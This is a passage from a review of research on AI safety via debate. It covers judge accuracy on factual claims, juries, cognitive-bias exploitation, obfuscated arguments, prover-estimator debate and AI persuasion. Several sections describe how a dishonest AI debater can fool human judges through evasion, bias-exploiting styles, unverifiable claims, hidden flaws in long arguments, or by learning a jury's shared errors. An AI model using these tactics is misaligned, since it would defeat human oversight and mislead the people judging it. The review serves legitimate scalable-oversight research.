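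The closest evidence to such a test comes from judges who had initially given a wrong answer with confidence of 70 or more. After a debate, 33.3% of them changed to the right answer, compared with 41.9% after a consultancy. The difference is not significant (p = 0.29), but there is no sign that debate was better at correcting firmly held mistakes. Among wrong answers initially given with confidence below 40, 61.5% became right after a debate and 53.6% after a consultancy, which is also not a significant difference.

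The COVID-19 judges held strong general beliefs that were mostly irrelevant to the questions, while the technology judges held weaker beliefs that were directly relevant. Neither group is a good proxy for people with strong beliefs about the specific claim being debated.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a corrected belief carries over to related questions. A further 89 people read a debate on one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same subject. After the supersonic debate about American policy, for instance, the question might be whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the question asked before the debate and 58.4% on the different question asked after it. The researchers infer that the benefit appears to transfer, because 58.4% is close to the 57.6% of the main condition. But neither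 figure is significantly above chance, and the uncertainty interval for the difference between them runs from −15 to +13 points, so the result is consistent with both full transfer and no transfer.

### Confidence without accuracy

In the technology study, judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 after a consultancy, although they were no more accurate. After a debate, it rose from 58 to 68. A persuasive consultant evidently made judges surer of whatever they ended up believing, and the opponent in a debate limited that effect.

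The COVID-19 study measured the same problem with Brier scores, for which lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. A judge who always answered 50% would score 0.25, so the consultancy judges did worse than that and the debate judges only slightly better. Some of this may come from the confidence scale, which ran from 0 to 100. On a true-or-false question, a person who thinks an answer is less than 50% likely should choose the other one, yet some judges gave confidences below 40. They may have meant "not very sure" rather than a probability.

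Judges were overconfident after both procedures, especially when they reported more than 80% confidence, whereas Khan and colleagues' judges had been underconfident. Confidence still helped somewhat to identify reliable answers. When Carro and colleagues pooled verdicts from several debate conditions and kept only those with confidence of 75 or more, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 74.0%. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75.0% and left 27.6% of the verdicts. Similar filtering had worked better in the reading experiment, where it brought accuracy to 94%.

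### Voting and discussion

Theorists have proposed juries to protect against individual judges' errors, and the technology study is an early test of the idea with people. Carro and colleagues formed juries after the fact by sorting the individual verdicts of 216 people into 72 groups of three, with everyone in a group having read the same debate. They then counted how often the majority was right.

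The majority was right in 31 of the 72 groups (43.1%) before the debate and 45 (62.5%) afterwards. When the researchers gave more weight to confident votes, the figures were 33 (45.8%) and 47 (65.3%). The gain after the debate was significant with both methods (p = 0.028). Weighting votes by confidence added only two correct groups before the debate and two afterwards, so its apparent advantage may not hold up in a larger experiment.

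Simple probability accounts for most of what voting added. If each judge is right with probability p and their errors are independent, the chance that a majority of three is right is:

3p² − 2p³

If three judges vote independently and each has a 59% chance of being right, roughly the accuracy of all 324 debate judges, the majority is right 63% of the time. If each has a 41% chance, the majority is right 37% of the time. Voting therefore improves accuracy only when judges are more likely to be right than wrong. On a question where nearly everyone starts with the same false belief and the debate does not shift it, adding judges would make the majority more likely to be wrong.

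Discussion did not make people significantly more accurate. In one condition, groups of two to four people who had read a debate talked it over in a chat room for three to ten minutes, while a researcher encouraged everyone to take part. Accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. In another, each person exchanged messages with two language models, one assigned to each statement, and accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1% (p = 1.0 after correction). This second condition resembles giving people another short debate. Average confidence rose by about five points in both conditions.

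Few participants changed their answers during the group discussions, and those who did were about as likely to switch to the wrong answer as to the right one. They had all read the same transcript, were not allowed to look anything up and rarely knew the subject, so they had little new information to give each other. A group whose members had read different debates, or knew different things, might have gained more from discussion.

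### Model judges on the same claims

Both teams repeated their experiments with model judges, and the results do not agree well with each other or with the human ones.

Rahman and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to judge as if it were one of their participants, with that person's age, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. GPT-4o playing these characters was right in 78.5% of debates when the debaters knew the assumed character and 77.3% when they didn't. GPT-4o without a character scored 69.8%, and people scored 70.1%. Why the characters helped is unclear. They did not make the model's verdicts more like those of the people it was imitating, since agreement was 66.1% with a character and 67.9% without one.

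In the technology study, model judges could already answer most of the questions correctly before reading any arguments. When Claude Sonnet 4 was not assigned a belief, its accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% after a debate, which was not quite significant, and from 84.4% to 76.6% after a consultancy, which was significant (p = 0.041). GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% with debate, while three other commercial models showed no significant change. The smallest judge, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

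The "weaker AI models" in the paper's title are weaker than the debaters. Claude Sonnet 4 was right far more often than the human judges, even after its accuracy fell. The title contrasts how much debate improved on each judge's first answer, and a judge who starts at 85% accuracy has much less to gain. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks.

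To create model judges that started out wrong, the researchers instructed models to hold either the true or the false general belief. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4 answered in line with its assigned belief more often. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with the false belief instead rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These figures are hard to interpret because the instructions told the model to answer from the assigned point of view but also to revise it if the arguments were strong enough. A model that keeps the false belief may just be following the first instruction.

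Discussion among model judges led to conformity. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge in the minority after the debate changed its answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When panels had to agree, these rates were 54% and 5%. The accuracy of panels that had to agree fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, and voting without discussion was more accurate.

Carro and colleagues also found that a judge who alone held the right answer gave way to the others more often than a judge who alone held a wrong one (26% against 18%). They suggest that false positions may have been more persuasive, contrary to the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The evidence for this is thin, because the difference was not significant after they adjusted for the judges' confidence (p = 0.22), and it reversed in panels that mixed different models and personas. Discussion raised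 the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%. Either the variety of models or the variety of personas could be responsible, because the researchers changed both together. Adding more judges of the same kind did not significantly improve accuracy.

### Why accuracy was lower than on reading questions

The table compares the gains in these two studies with the gain on hidden-text questions, each as a share of the possible improvement. Neither of the later teams measured how well judges would do with plenty of time and all the sources, so the last column assumes that such judges would score 100%.

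| Experiment | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, reading questions | 60% | 88% | 70% |
| Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 claims | 63.2% | 70.1% | 19% |
| Carro and colleagues, main debate condition | 41.3% | 57.6% | 28% |
| Carro and colleagues, all 324 debate judges | 48.5% | 58.6% | 20% |

The most likely explanation is that judges of the reading debates had verified quotes to rely on. In the technology study, a debater could only assert that a European fusion experiment had produced 59 megajoules of energy, while its opponent asserted that the experiment had failed. Khan and colleagues had warned about this problem of invented evidence. The COVID-19 debaters could cite journal articles, but a citation shows only that an article exists. The judge has to read and understand the article to learn whether it supports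 the claim.

Practice may also matter. Khan and colleagues' judges had weeks of practice, whereas the COVID-19 judges completed about nine debates each on average, and most people in the technology study had probably never seen an AI debate before the one they judged. No one has yet tested trained judges on disputed factual claims. Doing so would be a fairly simple way to find out how much training could narrow the gap.

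Judges in both of the later studies also gave an answer before the debate, and about three quarters of them kept it. People tend to defend an answer they have already given. Khan and colleagues' judges answered only after reading the debate. Asking for a first answer lets researchers count changes of mind, but it may reduce the gain they are trying to measure.

The answer key in the technology study is also less certain than the one for Khan and colleagues' carefully filtered questions. Carro and colleagues wrote their own statements and did not have experts check them. One general statement, marked as true, is that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs. Laboratories have printed tissue and small models of organs, but not a working heart or kidney, and someone who rejected the statement for that reason would be classed as holding a mistaken belief. A few items like this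 would lower measured accuracy even among judges who reasoned well.

Weak debaters do not plausibly explain the low accuracy in the technology study. Its debater, Claude Opus 4.5, is much more capable than the GPT-4-Turbo debaters that Khan and colleagues used, and its transcripts were not much shorter (up to 600 words, compared with 900). More capable debaters may be better at making a false answer plausible when there is no text to constrain them.

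### The need for an answer key

Opinions about COVID-19 and climate change often follow political lines, so these experiments come closer to public controversy than those that use questions about science fiction stories. But Rahman and colleagues kept only claims that reliable sources could settle. Their criterion allows a claim about how well a mask filters particles, but not the question of whether a government should require masks.

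Carro and colleagues wanted subjects that people hold opinions on and that also have an answer key. They found that these requirements conflict, because the most polarised subjects often have no agreed truth. They write that researchers could measure whether a debate on a subjective question changed people's beliefs, but that a change would not necessarily mean better judgement. In earlier debates on subjective questions, some of the same researchers measured the debaters' persuasiveness instead of the judges' accuracy.

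In the technology study, 43% of the people who spoke to a consultant changed their minds, compared with 25% of those in the main debate condition. More than half of those who changed their minds after a consultancy moved from a true statement to a false one. Without an answer key, a researcher couldn't have known this and might have concluded that consultancy was the better way to get people to reconsider.

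## Biases and misleading arguments that sway human judges

In both experiments on factual claims, some people switched from a right answer to a wrong one after reading a debate. A debater can win votes with an impressive style, an evasive reply or an argument too long to check, whether or not its answer is right. Some researchers have measured this by deliberately adding such features to debates, and others by having skilled people defend false answers as well as they could.

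### Debates written to exploit a bias

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had language models argue over four short detective stories. One debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers had been most inclined to blame. Each debater gave an account of the facts, an argument and a rebuttal. The rules barred them from inventing evidence, and the judges never saw the story.

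For each story, the researchers made one plain debate and 16 altered ones, for a total of 68 debates. In each altered debate, one side's argument and rebuttal used a style meant to exploit a known bias: extra length, professional-sounding jargon, faulty logic, or repeated appeals to the facts stated at the start. The altered side was right in half of these debates, so the researchers could separate the effect of the style from the effect of having the right answer.

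The judges were 400 people recruited through Prolific, of whom 369 passed checks on attention and reading speed. Each judged one debate and earned a 50-cent bonus for picking the culprit. Of the 297 who read an altered debate, 174 (59%) sided with the debater who used the altered style. Liu and colleagues estimated an average shift of 8.6 percentage points towards that debater (uncertainty interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002). The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

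The 8.6 points are half the difference between two groups of altered debates. Judges chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when that speaker had the altered style and 49.7% of the time when the second speaker had it. In the plain debates, 70.8% of judges chose the first speaker, so compared with those debates, the altered style apparently helped second speakers a great deal and first speakers not at all. Only 72 people judged plain debates, so this difference may be due to chance.

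Two features of the design probably made the effect larger than it would be in an ordinary debate. The researchers kept an altered debate only if it changed the verdict of at least one of six model judges in the intended direction and moved none the other way. They also reused the opponent's speeches from the plain version, so the opponent could not respond to the new style or point out a fallacy. The experiment therefore does not test Liu and colleagues' conclusion that style can sway judges even when the other side has the opportunity to respond.

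The judges' low accuracy may be more worrying for debate than the shift. Calculated from the published counts, they picked the culprit only about 51% of the time, in plain and altered debates alike. Debaters with the right answer had no advantage even before anyone altered the style. The innocent suspects were chosen for looking guilty, the debates had no verified quotes, and most judges had no training beyond a short practice round. Khan and colleagues' judges, who reached 88%, had verified quotes and weeks of practice.

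The altered style helped the right side as often as the wrong one, so overall accuracy did not fall in the altered debates. By the same calculation, judges were right about 60% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit had the altered style and about 43% of the time when the opponent had it.

A rough calculation suggests how much such a style could affect accuracy elsewhere. In Liu and colleagues' statistical model, it multiplies a debater's odds of winning by 1.44. Judges who are right 88% of the time favour the correct side by odds of 7.3 to 1. If only the debater on the wrong side used the style, and it worked equally well, those odds would fall to 5.1 to 1 and accuracy to 84%. Judges who start at 60% would fall to 51%. The same style therefore lowers accuracy most when the evidence leaves judges nearly undecided.

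### What the judges noticed

After giving their verdicts, judges answered questions about bias in the debate. Of those who had read an altered debate, 55% reported noticing bias, compared with 49% of those who had read a plain one. Only 88 of the 297 judges of altered debates (30%) correctly named the side with the altered style, and 33 (11%) also identified the type of bias.

The 88 judges who correctly named the biased debater had voted for that debater less often than the other judges had (48% against 63%, p = 0.014). Noticing the style may have made them more wary. But they were asked after giving their verdict, and judges who had just rejected a debater may have been more willing to call that debater biased. They were about as accurate as the rest (52% against 51%). Familiarity with the particular bias didn't protect judges either, and the most confident judges were right less than half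 the time.

Of the 242 judges who explained their verdicts in writing, nine based their verdict on a contradiction in the story or the testimony, and all nine picked the culprit. Eight of them had read an altered debate. Two of those eight sided with the manipulated debater, compared with 63% of the other judges who explained a verdict on an altered debate. Nine judges are too few to show that looking for contradictions protects a judge, and all nine judged the same story, the one judges found easiest.

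Physical evidence seemed to help judges in a story about a stolen necklace. The thief's high heels had left marks in the carpet, while an innocent colonel wore a baggy suit with large pockets. Among judges who relied on physical evidence, 29 of 34 were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. Across all four stories, however, judges who cited physical evidence sided with the manipulated debater 69% of the time.

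Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. They treat this as evidence that people favour the first speaker. But that debater always spoke first in two stories and always spoke second in the other two, so the gap may only mean that the stories where the debater spoke first were easier.

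### Skilled people defending false answers

Liu and colleagues told their models which styles to use, but in 2019 a team at OpenAI let human debaters find their own ways to win. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe this work in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*. One debater defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a worse one by any means available. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that require a good grasp of concepts but little mathematics. One problem is whether the water level in a glass rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts.

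The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate. Free-form debates fell short of this and did not work reliably even with very capable, motivated judges who spent about an hour on each one.

Dishonest debaters often avoided the question that would have exposed them. In one exchange, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still be the same if the density varied within the ice. The opponent asked what "varying" meant and added an unrelated question, which used up the turn. Judges found it hard to keep track of which objections the debaters had answered. A dishonest debater could also divide up a problem in a misleading way at the start and then make only true statements within that framework. An honest debater who had to attack that framework tended to do worse than one who had set out a case first.

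The team responded by changing the rules. Each debater now made a few short claims, the other side objected to some of them, and the next round dealt with a single disputed objection. The judge decided the whole debate on its last and narrowest point, as in the 2018 prime-counting game. The new rules made evasion harder but gave dishonest debaters more to gain from ambiguity. With only 250 characters for an argument, they could write something vague and decide later what it had meant.

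Barnes and colleagues used cross-examination to deal with ambiguity. A debater could question a copy of its opponent from the point when the opponent made a claim, before it knew which part of the argument would be attacked. A dishonest debater therefore had to settle every detail in advance or risk contradicting itself. Human debaters can't be copied, so in the human experiments a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered instead.

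These rules addressed the problems the team had already found, but dishonest debaters could still exploit arguments too large for either side to check.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

In *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem*, Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048 as an example, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Computers can quickly show that such a number is not prime without finding its factors, and nobody knows a practical way to find the factors of this one.

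Suppose a dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 is prime. In a version with more steps, the debater divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into a million ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. If every claim were true, the number would be prime. But only 999,999 are true. The other is false because its range contains the smaller of the number's two prime factors.

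The honest debater knows that one claim must be false, but neither debater can identify it without factoring the number. If the judge examines one range at random, the chance of picking the false claim is one in a million. Checking half of the ranges would still miss it half the time.

The judge could count the length of the dishonest debater's argument against them, but honest arguments can be just as long. To show that the number is not prime, the honest debater has to prove that the computer's test is reliable, which takes many steps. The dishonest debater can reply that one of the steps must be wrong, without saying which. Whether the long argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees an opponent who insists that it contains a mistake somewhere and a sample of steps that all look correct.

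In the 2018 prime-counting game, Bob could always point to a false half because the theory let him do any amount of counting. Debaters with limited computing power cannot always do this. Barnes and Christiano concluded that such debaters can establish only claims in a class called MA, roughly those with a proof short enough to write out and check. The original theory covered the far larger class PSPACE.

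They did not think this example would defeat a real debate, because the honest side could explain why factoring is so much harder than testing for primality. Their physics debates worried them more, because for every question they had studied, they could build a false argument of this kind that seemed impossible to tell from an honest one. The honest arguments were also long. Diagrams that covered less than half of the argument had about 30 steps, and a judge who is 99% sure of each of 60 independent steps should be only about 55% sure that all of them are right.

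One reader suggested that the honest debater should start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is of this suspicious kind. The reply was that an expert may find it hard to explain the reasons for suspicion to a layperson. A physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may correctly sense that an approach will get messy without having a step-by-step argument. Barnes and Christiano expected debate to work poorly for this sort of knowledge, which people acquire by seeing many examples.

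Letting the debaters write everything out doesn't always work either. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, explains that a computation can be short in the form a model uses but far too long to write down in a form a person can follow. Breaking the problem into smaller parts was meant to let the judge follow one short path through the longer version, but hidden flaws undermine this method.

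### Estimating instead of locating

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a theoretical reply that changes the second debater's task. One debater, the prover, still divides a claim into parts. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each part is true instead of having to find the false part. The prover must then identify an estimate that is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point.

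With RSA-2048, the estimator can give each of a million ranges the same one-in-a-million chance of containing a factor. These chances add up to one expected factor, so the judge has no reason to accept that the number is prime. To gain anything, the dishonest prover would have to show that a particular estimate is wrong, which it can't do because it doesn't know where the factor is.

The proof relies on computational indistinguishability, an idea from cryptography. Two things are computationally indistinguishable if no feasible amount of computing can tell them apart. The estimator's probabilities don't have to match the truth, as long as a prover with similar computing power cannot show where they differ.

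A dishonest estimator could misuse this freedom by slightly lowering its probability for every step of a sound argument. No single estimate would be far enough off for the prover to challenge, but together they could get the argument rejected. The proof therefore assumes that an honest prover has a stable argument, one whose conclusion survives small errors in the probabilities of its parts. An argument with several independent lines of evidence for the same conclusion can be stable, but a long deduction that fails if any step is wrong usually isn't.

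The protocol solves the problem only for questions that have a stable argument, and the proof doesn't show how many of the questions people care about have one. The judge also still decides the small questions at the end of the debate, so a bias in those decisions would affect the outcome.

### Growing surer of a wrong answer

Looking things up gives judges another way to catch false claims, but most debate experiments have not allowed it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, recruited 106 freelancers in Britain to answer 48 questions each on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and GPT-4 had answered 75% of the questions correctly. Participants knew it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time".

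Participants gave a probability for each answer before and after reading GPT-4's response. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using other AI systems, and gave a final probability. Half also received six suggestions from GPT-4 on how to check its answer.

Participants given suggestions were right 73% of the time, and those without them were right 74% of the time. Each participant spent roughly 16 hours on research, but copying GPT-4's answer to every question would have scored 75%. The suggestions were not very good, since experts thought only 39% of those for the questions GPT-4 got wrong would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

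On average, doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, although the increase was smaller than when it was right. Several participants said they had found nothing to contradict the answer and took this as support for it. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits one's beliefs.

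A person who researches a model's answer and finds nothing against it should become somewhat more confident in it. Suppose the model is right 75% of the time, and research exposes 30% of its wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. Someone who finds nothing against an answer should then be 81% sure of it. But people who find a mistake should lose all confidence in the answer, so average confidence in wrong answers should fall from 75% to 57%. An increase in that average suggests that people gave too much weight to finding nothing. The result depends on only 12 wrong answers, so those questions may also have had unusually misleading material online.

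None of this was a debate, because no opponent searched for evidence against GPT-4's answer. In a preliminary experiment that came somewhat closer, 192 people talked to GPT-3.5 about difficult questions, and half of them also read an argument the model had written for each answer. Those who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, and the others 69%. The model alone was right 75% of the time, significantly better than the 69% but not the 73%. The arguments may have reduced how much accuracy people lost by overruling the model, but they did not help people do better than it.

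Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed both people and models working alone. On general-knowledge questions, participants who talked to the model least were most often right. This fits with people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. If a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions and accepts the model's answers to the rest, 75% of which are right, the pair scores 82.5% without the person catching any of the model's errors on those questions. Good results from a human and a model together therefore don't show that the human can supervise the model.

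Debate experiments usually hide from judges which answer a model would give on its own. In real use, someone supervising a trusted system would often know or guess that answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest testing oversight methods with judges who have this knowledge. They knew of no published result in which human judges using any such method did better than judges who were simply given a leading model's own answer.

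### Persuasion without an opponent

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how far a single speaker can change people's views when there is no opposing speaker. They analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people across four experiments. In most of these, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again.

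The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They had chosen the proposals, prepared for about eight hours and stood to win up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat on a neutral topic, and the AI models raised it by 4.6 points more. A coaching tool that let debaters practise against the AI narrowed the gap but did not close it.

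The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. It lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers limited its replies to about 55 words and added a similar delay. These limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%.

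Listeners were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners felt the speaker had lied or made things up. Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was linked as strongly to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones. An earlier study of political persuasion, cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, also found that conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive.

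When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate experiment, the AI persuaded people to give 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than professional fundraisers did.

These conversations resemble consultancy more than debate, since nobody could dispute a false claim or supply a fact the speaker had left out. The finding that a skilled lone speaker can move people a long way is consistent with the debate experiments, where judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues never put two persuaders in the same conversation, so their results do not contradict the finding that skilled debaters can help a judge.

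Their main experiments also had no right answers, so the ratings cannot show whether anyone moved towards a better view.

The debate format removes part of the AI's advantage. Two copies of a model write equally fast, and experimenters usually give both the same word limit, so neither can win just by producing more claims. But correcting an inaccurate claim works only if the judge believes the correction, and Hackenburg's listeners rarely noticed on their own that a claim was false.

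### Shared errors and the case for juries

Majority votes produced modest gains in the technology study by Carro and colleagues. But voting helps less when judges make the same mistakes, and a dishonest debater could win by choosing arguments that fool many judges at once. Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata discuss such exploitation in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026), which Liu and colleagues cite on the benefits and weaknesses of juries. A more varied jury might share fewer mistakes.

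Suppose every judge is right 80% of the time on ordinary arguments but always falls for one particular trick. A large jury will rarely accept a false answer argued without the trick, but a debater who uses it will win every time, whether the jury has three members or 300.

A varied jury does better if different members have different weaknesses. Let f be the share of jurors who fall for the trick and p the accuracy of the rest. A large jury will then usually reach the right verdict if:

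(1 − f) × p > 1/2

If the jurors who aren't fooled by a trick judge correctly 80% of the time, the jury can tolerate a trick that fools up to 37.5% of its members. If they judge correctly 60% of the time, the limit is about 17%. A varied jury helps because any single trick fools fewer members, but jurors must also be reasonably good at judging arguments that don't exploit their weaknesses.

Liu and colleagues' detective debates did not meet that second condition. In their hardest story, about a missing briefcase, only 29% of the judges who explained their verdicts had picked the culprit. If three such judges voted independently, the majority would be right about 20% of the time. The judges came from 35 countries and varied widely in age, but this did not prevent them from making the same mistake. A jury needs members who evaluate arguments differently, and it is harder to recruit for that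 than for age or nationality.

A model trained by debating thousands of times in front of the same jury can learn which arguments win over most of its members, even if no single argument works on everyone. Drawing new jurors for each debate would make it harder to target particular people, but the model could still learn the most common errors in the population they come from. Selecting judges who agree with one another, as Khan and colleagues did to get reliable verdicts, may make those errors more common in the jury.

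## Experiments on moral questions and substitutes for an answer key

No published experiment appears to have measured how accurately people judge debates between language models on moral or philosophical questions. When Carro and colleagues reviewed earlier debate research for their 2026 technology study, they listed only one experiment on subjective questions, which several of them had run the year before with a language model as the judge. Other researchers have tested how people respond to moral advice from a single chatbot. None of these experiments had an answer key, so each team instead measured outcomes such as votes, changes of mind or ratings of quality.

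### Debates about subjective questions

The 2018 case for debate rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* that someone who sincerely defends a false claim isn't lying. On a moral question, an experimenter can't establish which debater is defending a false claim, but can ask a model for its own view beforehand and then test whether it argues more persuasively for that view than against it.

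The researchers collected 300 questions, most of them moral dilemmas, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who has had a hard time and needs to pass the exam. They asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each question several times and in different wordings. They kept the 145 questions on which no model's answer changed with the wording.

In some debates, one model could choose its side after reading a description written to make the judge seem likely to reject the model's own view. The models often switched sides to suit the described judge, and rarely switched without a description. The real judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, never received these descriptions and was told to be objective. The choices therefore show what the models expected to work on a biased judge, but not whether it would have worked.

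Each debater had three turns of about 200 words. All four models had higher Elo ratings when they argued for their own view than when they argued against it. The researchers take this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

A simpler explanation is that the judge already agreed with the debaters. When both sides wrote their speeches at the same time, Haiku gave its most common answer to a question in 84.5% of its judgements on average, whichever models were debating. Coin flips would give about 58% over the 24 judgements on each question. Some of the dilemmas were also one-sided, such as whether a court judge should take a bribe to let a guilty defendant go. Developers train commercial chatbots in similar ways, so the debaters and Haiku probably shared many opinions. A model arguing for its own view would then usually have been arguing for the judge's too. The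 researchers acknowledge that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role, but did not measure them. They could separate the two explanations by testing questions on which the debater and the judge disagreed beforehand.

Speaking order also affected the votes, though it has nothing to do with which moral view is right. In a second format, the second debater could read the first debater's speech before replying, and won far more than half of the debates in five of the six pairings of models. Part of this advantage may come from better rebuttals, since the second debater had an extra chance to attack and always had the last word.

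The researchers then had another model, GPT-5-chat, compare arguments that the same debater had written for and against its own view. GPT-5-chat rated the arguments against the debater's view higher for relevance, clarity and use of evidence (p < 0.0001 for each). The researchers suggest that lying may take more effort and lead to more elaborate arguments, as it does in people, but they doubt that this carries over to AI. Votes and quality ratings favoured opposite sides, so an experimenter who used quality as a stand-in for correctness would have reached the opposite conclusion from one who used votes. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), which tests model judges on more than 600 debate speeches rated by people, has the same limitation for this purpose, because a good speech can defend a wrong answer.

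### Moral advice from a chatbot

In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. They then gave this advice to people and reported the results in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023).

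Participants read one of ChatGPT's answers and then judged a version of the trolley problem. In the switch version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. The advice shifted judgements in both versions and reversed the majority view in the footbridge version. Afterwards, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. But the judgements they said they would have made without it depended heavily on which advice they had read.

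The same researchers later tested whether ChatGPT's influence depended on the reasons it gave. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), they gave 1,269 people the footbridge version and removed the reasons from half the answers. They also told some participants that the advice came from an unnamed moral advisor. The table gives the share of participants who thought pushing the stranger was right.

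| Named source | Advice | With reasons | Without reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Push | 70% | 77% |
| ChatGPT | Don't push | 27% | 23% |
| Moral advisor | Push | 75% | 78% |
| Moral advisor | Don't push | 18% | 19% |

Removing the reasons from the advice made no significant difference. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find dilemmas uncomfortable and welcome any advice that gets them out of one. A debate judge receives two opposite recommendations, so the judge can't resolve the dilemma just by following advice. But the judge could still side with the debater who sounds more confident instead of weighing the arguments.

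These experiments resemble consultancy, and they measure how much worse people do with wrong advice than with right advice, without needing an answer key. Among people who read ChatGPT's advice with reasons, those who got the wrong advice were 43 percentage points less likely to be right than those who got the right advice, and this gap is the same whichever answer is right. But every participant received some advice, so the figures can't separate the benefit of right advice from the harm of wrong advice. Both experiments also excluded anyone who couldn't recall the advice and its source, which removed 59% of the participants in the first one, so the effect may be smaller among people who pay less attention.

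In *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (2024), Ikeda tested 1,925 people and found that ChatGPT's advice influenced them about as much as an expert's, but that some decisions did not shift, particularly those based on negative emotions.

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared moral advice from GPT-4o with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who writes The Ethicist, a New York Times advice column. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than Appiah's, but the ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

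Style may explain some of these ratings. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations written by GPT-4 and by people, without telling them which were which. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the model's better ratings to its language. The human evaluations came from undergraduates, a lower standard than Appiah's.

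Someone who rates an answer "more morally correct" is making a moral judgement. Researchers study debate because they doubt that people can make such judgements reliably without help, so they can't use the same judgements to check whether the help worked.

### Professional philosophers as the answer key

Irrelevant details sway philosophers' moral judgements, which weakens the case for using their answers as a key, even though they have far more practice with moral arguments than most people. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order in which philosophers read hypothetical cases affected their judgements about as much as it affected other people's.

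The two researchers then tried to make this effect disappear in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015). They compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated the switch case and one other case, in random order, on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). In the other case, somebody either pushes a person into the path of a runaway boxcar or drops them there through a trapdoor.

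Participants rated the switch case 3.2 on average when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. They rated pushing and switching as equally bad 24% of the time when the switch case came first and 45% when the pushing case came first. The order effects were about the same size for philosophers and non-philosophers.

The researchers told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but order affected their answers just as much. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who specialised in ethics, claimed expertise on these cases, or said they had held a stable opinion beforehand.

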